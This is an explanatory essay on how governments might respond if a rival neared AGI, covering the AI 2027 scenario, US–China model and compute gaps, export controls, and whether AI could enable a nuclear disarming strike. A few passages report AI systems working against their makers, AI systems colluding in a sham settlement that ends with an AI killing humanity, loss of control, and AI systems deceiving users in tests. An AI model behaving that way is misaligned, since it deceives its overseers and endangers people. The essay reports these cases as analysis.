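# A rival state reaching AGI first: how intelligence services and militaries might respond, and the risk of war

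## What is the scenario, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. American companies lead the effort to build it, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Some strategists expect the first state with such a system to gain a large military advantage. A state that shares this view and expects to come second has a reason to interfere with its rival's work. Scholars of international security have therefore begun to ask what a government would do if it learned that a rival was about to build AGI, and whether it might go to war to stop it.

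Suppose an intelligence service tells its head of government that a rival state is months away from AGI. The service is fairly confident, based on a source in the rival's leading laboratory and satellite pictures of a very large new data centre. The leaders can wait and hope that the report is wrong or that the new system will matter less than people fear. They can copy the rival's work, for instance by stealing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They can also sabotage the project, most likely by hacking it, or attack the data centre with missiles. Waiting does no immediate harm but may leave their country much worse off later. An attack could start a war at once, over a danger that might never have come.

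### The story in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of events like this month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. In the scenario, an invented American company, OpenBrain, leads an invented Chinese one, DeepCent, so the Chinese leadership gets the alarming reports.

In the story, by mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models). The General Secretary nationalises Chinese AI research and sends most new chips to a guarded zone at a nuclear power plant. His spies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They wait for a stronger model, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can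 triple the pace of OpenBrain's research into better algorithms. The theft takes less than two hours. A monitoring program flags the transfer, and the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in response. These do little damage, because Chinese engineers have cut the zone off from outside networks. Both governments move forces around Taiwan.

By August 2027 AI systems are doing much of the AI research in both countries, and a small lead starts to grow into a large one. OpenBrain's systems make algorithmic progress 25 times as fast and DeepCent's make it 10 times as fast, so each month adds about fifteen months of ordinary progress to the gap. The Pentagon draws up a plan, as a last resort, for kinetic strikes (attacks with physical weapons) on Chinese data centres. In Beijing some officials want to steal the weights again, while others want to move against Taiwan, where one company,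 TSMC, makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Chinese diplomats sound out the Americans about an arms control treaty, without success.

*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on despite signs that its newest system is working against its makers. DeepCent is now three months behind, and the General Secretary offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. The president refuses because America is winning. In the other ending, OpenBrain stops to repair its system and loses its lead, but the president gives it most of its American competitors' computing power, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent. The two sides' systems are about equally capable at this point, but Chinese leaders fear the lead America will have later and consider going to war if they cannot get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss war, a pause, a joint research project and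 an international inspection agency, but the two governments do nothing.

Neither ending of *AI 2027* contains a war between the United States and China. In both, the American and Chinese AI systems work out a settlement. In the racing ending, the settlement is a sham, and the AI that results from it kills humanity. *AI 2027* nonetheless lists war as one of three ways the race can end, along with a deal and "effective surrender".

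*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence that any government would behave this way. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which makes it more plausible, but someone who plays a Chinese leader in an exercise is still guessing what a real one would do. According to a note in the scenario, its authors' median estimates for when AGI would arrive ranged from 2028 to 2035 at publication, all later than 2027.

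The story's technical predictions have so far held up better than its political ones. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the story, estimated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. But the large Chinese consolidation that the story places in mid-2026 had not happened as far as the forecasters could tell, though they add that they are not China experts. That miss matters more than the technical accuracy for a question about what governments would do. Vice President JD Vance read the story, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

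### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, define it as human-level or superhuman cognition "across a wide variety of tasks". The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* requires a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI that could do the ordinary work of a programmer, a tax accountant, a translator and a staff officer would arguably meet the first definition, but it would fail the second if the best accountants still did better. So an intelligence report that a rival is "months from AGI" could refer to two quite different systems.

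Superintelligence is much more capable than AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *AI 2027* gives the example of a system much better than Einstein at physics and much better than Bismarck at politics. Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. In the racing version of the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027 and has superintelligence by December, because the first system does the research that leads to the second. Whether progress could be that fast is disputed, and much of the case for an early attack depends on it, because a state in second place would have time to catch up if the step took ten years.

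A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects a rival to be stronger later. Bombing a data centre this year, for fear of the weapons its AI might design next year, would be preventive. A preemptive attack is one a state makes because it believes the rival is about to strike. The standard example is hitting missiles while their crews are fuelling them. People often confuse the two terms. CNAS (2025), for instance, described a proposed policy of "military preemption" to ensure that nobody can build AGI, which is strictly prevention. The distinction matters because the two kinds of attack call for different evidence. Leaders need signs of a coming attack to justify preemption, whereas for prevention they rely on a forecast of what a rival will be able to do and what it will then want to do, and both parts of that forecast can be wrong.

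Suppose a government believes that its rival will finish a new model next week and disable the government's nuclear forces by cyberattack the same day. An attack on the rival's data centre would be hard to classify as either preemption or prevention. But in the ordinary case, the model is months away and there is no sign of hostile plans, so an attack would be preventive.

States can also frighten one another without meaning to. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese officials harden the guarded zone against American hackers, which also shelters a project that the Americans fear. The Americans tighten their controls on chip exports to protect their lead, which gives the Chinese more reason to expect the gap to grow. This can happen even if neither side wants domination. The underlying logic, according to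 Hendrycks and colleagues, is that states with no authority above them have to rely on their own strength.

In nuclear strategy, a second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines provide it because an attacker who destroyed every silo and airfield would still face the missiles at sea. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. Two states whose submarines are safely hidden have little to gain from striking first, since the other side can retaliate. If one of them expects AI to reveal the other's submarines next year, a possibility that Hendrycks and colleagues raise, the state that stands to lose its hiding places has a reason to act this year, even though neither arsenal has changed.

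### Where the idea came from

Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote about the problem in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Shulman asked how an intelligence explosion would differ from the historical experience with nuclear weapons.

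Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) made an argument that is still central to the subject. They reasoned that better drones do not upset the balance between leading militaries, because a state that is slightly behind can rely on older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion is different because it speeds up the development of every new weapon. Rivals only a few months behind could be many technological generations behind in the weapons they can field, and the leader might then be able to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent safely. Later writers call a lead of this kind a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for a state to impose its will on all others. Shulman and Armstrong cited the first five nuclear powers as evidence that a head start of months or years was realistic. Those states first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet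 Union needed four years to follow the United States even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

They also thought that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable plants, they wrote, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. They added that a state that cheated in secret might become too strong to punish. The point about computers is out of date, because training the strongest models now takes enormous data centres, which *AI 2027* notes are hard to miss. That makes a treaty easier to check than it seemed in 2011, but it also gives an attacker a target.

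*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, models the race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them or, more surprisingly, more information. The disaster in the model is an accident with the AI rather than a war, so the result does not carry over directly to the scenario of the intelligence report. Still, it is a reason not to assume that better spying necessarily makes a race safer.

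For years this remained a concern of people who worked on the long-term risks of AI. RAND began an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, and in 2025 the topic entered security studies in earnest. That March, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which moved the discussion from racing to sabotage by arguing that states could deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to wreck the project. *AI 2027* followed in April. In September Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers whose contributors disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Miles Brundage argues that rapid development leads to corner-cutting and could end in accidents, misuse or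 violent conflict. Sarah Kreps thinks that most of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate, and that getting through it faster could make things more stable.

By 2026, some of the attention had shifted to the belief behind the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace an all-out race to the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If they are right, and enough leaders believe in this advantage, they could start a war over it even if it does not exist.

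### Four phases

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what the United States and China would then have to decide. He does not forecast whether or when this will happen. He divides the problem into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is on the cusp of it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do.

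The intelligence report belongs to the second phase. Sabotage and attack are most tempting in this phase, because the danger is close but can still be prevented. In the first phase the danger is further off, and leaders have time for export controls, spying and talks. In the third it is too late for prevention, and the opponent might already have new weapons to use against an attacker. The state that is behind could still copy its rival's AGI, and Stokes advises the United States to prepare to do so in case China builds AGI first. He also doubts that AGI would bring instant domination, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail. The fourth phase looks more like the present relation between nuclear powers, though *AI 2027* includes a year or more of frantic arms-building in it.

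Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable. An early model in *AI 2027* knows more facts than any human and practically every programming language, but is bad at video games it has not played before. If systems improve unevenly like this, there may be no particular day when one becomes AGI, and Mitre and Predd acknowledge that the threshold may be unknowable. Secrecy could also make AGI's emergence hard to observe. In the same scenario, the company OpenBrain keeps its Agent-2 model to itself, and the only outsiders who know what it can do are a few dozen American officials and the Chinese spies.

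A government in that position would not know which phase it was in. It might attack a rival to stop it from getting AGI when the rival already had it or was still years away.

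## Is China trying to build AGI, and how far behind is it?

To know which phase it was in, a government would have to find out what its rival is aiming for and how far it has come. The evidence on China's aims is mixed. In his study for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of Chinese AI policy and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mix of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one.

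### What Chinese leaders and companies want

The Chinese government's main AI programme focuses on adoption. Under the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that this target is vague and hard to measure, but the target still suggests where the government is putting its effort.

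China's AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does mention general AI, but only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave one country lasting control over the rest. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require.

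The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, interprets the same policies very differently. It says that Beijing and several provinces began writing AGI into local programmes in 2020, and that the AI+ plan contains targets linked to AGI. Party leaders want both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and think each helps the other. Some of this disagreement may come from translation. According to Transformer, the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who puts it in a plan could mean a human-level system or just one with many uses.

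Company leaders are more direct. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, told his staff in a July memo that the company was still committed to AGI. Rhodium Group describes AGI as DeepSeek's mission too, and Transformer says the same of Alibaba. But these companies have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese AI companies as "playing a different game" from the American race to AGI, although they too are rushing to build world-class models.

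Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American method, which is mostly to train language models with more and more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. People who hold this view expect robots and self-driving cars to be the best route to AGI, according to the policy journal American Affairs. If they are right, a Chinese AGI could come from a robotics programme rather than a giant data centre.

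The Chinese government's aims may matter less than they seem to, because a Chinese company could build AGI without a national plan and the state could then take it over. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the Communist Party's requests. A Chinese analyst would also have trouble judging American intentions. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build it.

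### How large the gap is

Most measurements of the gap use open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best American models are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open and closed models using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The first publicly available closed model to score at least as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model.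 Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and measured to that date the lag was 52 days.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Barry's research group, Epoch AI, combines many cybersecurity tests into one score. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

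That comparison did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December the British government's AI Security Institute tested Kimi on three simulated computer networks, where Kimi did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute concludes that the gap in hacking ability has stayed about the same since July, when it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

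The estimated gap depends on the test used. On Epoch AI's general index, open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, which would make the followers look closer than they are. People who follow the race tend to give estimates in the upper part of this range. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

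Most of these figures compare publicly available models, though the cybersecurity tests also cover Anthropic's more restricted Mythos models. Companies may have a model for some time before releasing it. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners about two weeks before everyone else, and the AI Security Institute mentions that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. Chinese companies may also have stronger models in reserve, and nothing forces them to publish the weights of their best one. The true gap is larger than the public one if American companies hold their models back for longer, but it would be smaller if a Chinese company stopped releasing its best work. Three months is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long China would need to follow the United States to AGI.

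### What sets the pace

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

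Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and thinks it matters more than a few months of research. As AI systems take over AI research, a country with more compute can run more artificial researchers and more experiments at once. A small lead could then grow quickly, as it does in *AI 2027*. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

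China's shortage comes largely from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips since October 2022. Huawei makes its own AI chips, but Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that its total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Chinese developers have still stayed close to their American rivals by using smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in foreign data centres and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved against all three.

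Losing access to rented foreign chips may hurt Chinese AI companies most. They were renting foreign compute equal to about a million H100s in 2026, according to a South China Morning Post figure repeated in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is about twelve times the capacity of the Huawei data centre. Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented foreign compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Earlier in the year, however,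 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, which researchers cited in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) consider a threat to the American advantage.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a developer copy abilities for a fraction of what they cost to create, and Remler describes it as part of a wider Chinese effort to gain ground at every stage of the AI supply chain. People disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. An American official told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026) that the US government sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation works better for catching up than for overtaking, since it requires a stronger model to learn from.

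Chinese engineers have made their own advances, partly because they have had to. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, testified to Congress that DeepSeek and Moonshot had redesigned the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, greatly reducing the memory and computation it needs. Export controls cannot prevent such advances, which let developers do more with each chip.

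Electricity is China's clearest advantage. According to Rhodium Group, power supply is a main limit on new data centres outside China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that the enormous number of power plants China is building could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power lets Huawei run less efficient chips, but it does not help the company make more of them. Talent mostly favours the United States. Wang points out that American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers with higher pay and much more compute, so the chip controls may also be leading researchers to leave China.

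### Is there really a race?

Some critics think that the race to AGI is partly a story told by American companies and officials. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the story "powerful, yet misleading". Transformer makes the case more fully and focuses largely on who gained from the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Wang and Eric Schmidt, who also appears in Transformer's account, both co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

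This history does not settle much, because people can profit from a warning that is true. The funding does not settle much either, since the foundation Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also paid for Remler's report on the Chinese threat. China's actions, particularly its focus on adoption and its failure to pool compute, are better evidence for the critics.

The Jamestown Foundation replies that adoption and the pursuit of AGI are parts of one strategy, so evidence of adoption does not count against the pursuit of AGI. Remler thinks the argument over who is ahead misses the point, because a Chinese system that could run a cyber campaign by itself would threaten the United States even if an American system were better. Other papers take positions in between. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but thinks the idea of a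 single decisive race for AGI is incomplete. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends preparing for a "marathon" of adoption instead of a sprint.

The critics are probably right that the Chinese government has not made AGI its overriding goal. But Chinese companies are pursuing it, and when a Chinese model trails its American equivalent by only two or three months, the race is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. Talk of a race could also help create one. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American government's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

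### Who has more reason to fear being second?

On present evidence, China is behind the United States. Its models trail on every measure above, it has much less compute, and it has relied on American chips and models that the United States is now trying to withhold. If Parrack is right about compute, China's position could get worse quickly once AI does most of the research.

A state that is behind will only be afraid if it thinks second place is dangerous. Chinese officials who see AI as something like electricity can treat a six-month American lead as an economic problem. If they came to believe, as some American strategists do, that the first state with AGI could dominate the others, they would see the same lead as a threat to China's survival. They might then also see US chip export controls as an attempt to make that lead permanent.

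A surprise could leave the United States behind instead. A Chinese laboratory might find a method that needs far less compute, or robotics might turn out to be the right route to AGI. Parrack also considers the objection that American companies might slow down for safety reasons and accidentally lose their lead. Many American officials already believe that reaching AGI first is decisive, so they might react faster to falling behind than Chinese leaders have.

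## What military advantage would the first state gain?

AGI might suddenly give one state "decisive wonder weapons", meaning weapons so far ahead of existing defences that their owner could defeat another great power. Nobody can describe such a weapon in detail, because the AI would have to invent it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the usual candidates: a cyberattack that disarms the enemy completely, sensors that reveal every unit on a battlefield or every nuclear missile, and a machine commander that outthinks and outpaces human ones. Wonder weapons are the first of five hard national security problems posed by AGI that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed in February 2025. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, takes up their list in his chapter for Perry World House.

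The boldest forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, producing hacking that cripples much of an enemy's forces, swarms of autonomous drones and impenetrable missile defences. Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory, reach a milder conclusion in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*. They think the weapons America is now buying, which it planned before capable AI existed, cannot protect the country by themselves.

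Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between "subnuclear dominance" and a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance would be far superior in everything short of nuclear war. It might be able to sink a rival's navy and shut down its power grid, but it would still risk losing its own cities if it pushed the rival too far. A state with a strategic monopoly could also neutralise the rival's nuclear weapons, which would remove that risk. Against another nuclear power, only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage.

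### From AGI to power

A state would not have either kind of superiority on the day it finished its AGI. Stokes's CNAS study describes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Each mechanism has weak points, and Stokes argues that a state would gain from AGI only if the system did specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

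Economic growth could give the leader more factories, more weapons and more money for allies. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself and lasts. But a lead might be temporary, because rivals can copy the technology or buy what it produces. Wealth also matters less in war than it used to. Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

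Fearon expects AI propaganda mostly to make people more suspicious and divided. An AI that could persuade anyone of anything would be extremely powerful, but he thinks this is fanciful. Weisiger adds that people in an occupied country might resist harder if they believed they were hearing AGI propaganda.

A state that lost control of its AGI could be worse off than if it had reached AGI second, and its rival might suffer too. Militaries already face a milder version of this problem. According to Foreign Policy (2026), general-purpose AI systems fail in novel ways, are vulnerable to hacking and have deceived their own users in tests.

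The political effects could help or hurt the first state. Other countries might side with it to get access to its AI, or against it because they are afraid. Mass unemployment could weaken it at home, so Stokes recommends programmes to protect social cohesion.

The claim that the first state would gain a decisive advantage is strongest for new military capabilities, and most of the argument has been about them.

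### Why nuclear weapons are the main obstacle

Fearon argues that AGI will not undo the nuclear revolution. He takes his account of that revolution from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Before 1945 a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them even while it is losing the war. A conflict between two nuclear states is therefore like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

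Even if the United States had AGI and the best conventional forces in history, China could respond to an attempt to overthrow its government by threatening to destroy Los Angeles. The threat would be easy to believe because China's leaders would be fighting for survival. To remove it, the United States would have to destroy China's nuclear weapons before they were launched or intercept them in flight. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

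*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the fullest case against this view. Pimpale says an attacker who wanted to disarm a nuclear power would have to prevent it from launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, shoot down whatever survived, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. None of this is physically impossible, but it has been too expensive to do at the necessary scale. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

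In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale equates decisive strategic advantage with the ability to disarm all other nuclear states at once. For the United States, that would mean disarming Russia as well as China. A president who disarmed only China would still face Russia's arsenal, and Russia would have just seen China lose its own.

### A disarming strike

The attacker first has to locate the enemy's submarines, trucks carrying missiles, aircraft in the air and any warheads hidden underground, and know where all of them are at the same moment.

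In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that AI will not solve this problem. Fearon summarises the argument and largely agrees with it. The attacker would have to combine readings from very many sensors into one accurate picture, a task called sensor fusion. Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that no computer, perhaps not even a quantum computer, could do this well enough, because there is too little information and too much complexity. The defender can also make the task harder at will by adding decoys.

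Pimpale's answer is to collect far more information. Under some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. In clear weather, satellites with lasers could find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Once a satellite had found a submarine, underwater drones could follow it. The radar satellites could also track missile trucks on land. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. But the drones cannot yet operate well by themselves, and a submarine that escapes under cloud has to be found again.

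AI might also lead to better sensors. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond what the navy should have expected at the end of that submarine's life. One possible route is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make it practical to deploy very sensitive detectors for the magnetic traces of metal hulls. AI is showing promise in the search for such materials, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared.

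The defender can respond to all of this. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot go. A state could hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits. Submarine captains could choose their routes by rolling dice, and an AI could not predict the result however intelligent it was. These steps would make a disarming strike harder, though some would create new dangers.

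The strike would have to be extremely reliable against each launcher to have a good chance of destroying them all. Suppose the defender has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the attacker would probably face retaliation from at least one launcher. If the chance for each launcher were 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all would be about 90%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.99% for each.

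Real failures would not be independent. A software error in the tracking system could save dozens of launchers at once. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw determines the whole outcome, so the strike destroys all 100 launchers 99% of the time and none of them 1% of the time. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 100 is 99%, compared with 37% if failures were independent. When the strike fails, however, the attacker faces 100 launchers instead of one or two. Better missiles would not help with this kind of flaw. If there is a 10% chance that the tracking system has one, the chance of complete success is at most 90%.

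Decoys give the attacker another way to fail. If the defender puts out 900 convincing fakes, the attacker has to hit 1,000 targets or tell the real launchers from the fakes. Suppose its sensors correctly identify 99% of the real launchers and its missiles destroy 99% of those. The chance that no launcher survives falls to about 13%. Firing two missiles at each target helps guard against missile malfunctions, but not against mistaking a real launcher for a fake.

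The attacker would also have to know which of these figures was right. To be 95% confident that a system works 99.9% of the time, engineers would need to see it succeed about 3,000 times in a row. They could test missiles and satellites separately, but they could never rehearse against the enemy's real launchers while the enemy was trying to hide them. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. It could run better simulations, but nobody could verify their assumptions.

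The calculation changes if China gets AGI first because, as Pimpale notes, the United States, Britain and France have no mobile launchers on land and so depend more on submarines. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of twelve American submarines would have about an 89% chance of destroying them all, because there are fewer targets. American silos do not move, so if the submarines were no longer safe, the United States would have to rely more on launching its land-based missiles before the Chinese ones arrived. However, a single surviving submarine can do much more damage than a single surviving truck-mounted launcher.

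Pimpale also thinks a disarming strike could kill far fewer people than one would have during the Cold War. Missiles were inaccurate then and needed large warheads to reliably destroy a silo, and the fallout would have killed tens of millions. Missiles that land within a few metres of their targets could use much smaller warheads. Pimpale suggests a strike might then kill tens of thousands, which is within the range of wars that states have been willing to start. This might weaken the taboo against such a strike, but it would not reduce the retaliation if the strike missed some of the enemy's weapons.

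Even a 90% chance of success would mean a one in ten chance of losing a city or more. Few leaders would take that risk in peacetime to gain dominance. They might take it in a crisis if they thought nuclear war was coming anyway, and Fearon considers this the more likely danger.

### Missile defence

The attacker does not have to destroy every missile on the ground if it can shoot down the rest. In the example with 100 launchers, suppose each carries one warhead and the attacker's interceptors stop 90% of the missiles that survive the strike. The chance that no missile gets through rises from 37% to about 90%, again assuming that failures are independent. A missile defence that would be useless against a full attack could therefore make a first strike much more attractive.

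The usual objection to missile defence is that it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always build more missiles than its opponent can afford to stop. Pimpale calls this comparison the cost-exchange ratio and thinks AI could reverse it. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, a state could afford tens of thousands of them in orbit. President Reagan's government considered such a system, called Brilliant Pebbles, in the 1980s, and the Trump administration's Golden Dome programme has revived the idea.

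Pimpale's own figures do not quite support this. Cutting the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a tenfold reduction is ambitious. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development make up 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI did all of this work at no cost, production would still cost 31–51% of the original total, so the overall cost would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and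 testing.

The argument also depends on the other side's costs staying the same, which they would if it had no comparable AI. But if China were only six months behind, its engineers would soon have similar help, and its missiles would become cheaper too. A lead in AI would have to be both large and long for the cost-exchange ratio to shift in the leader's favor.

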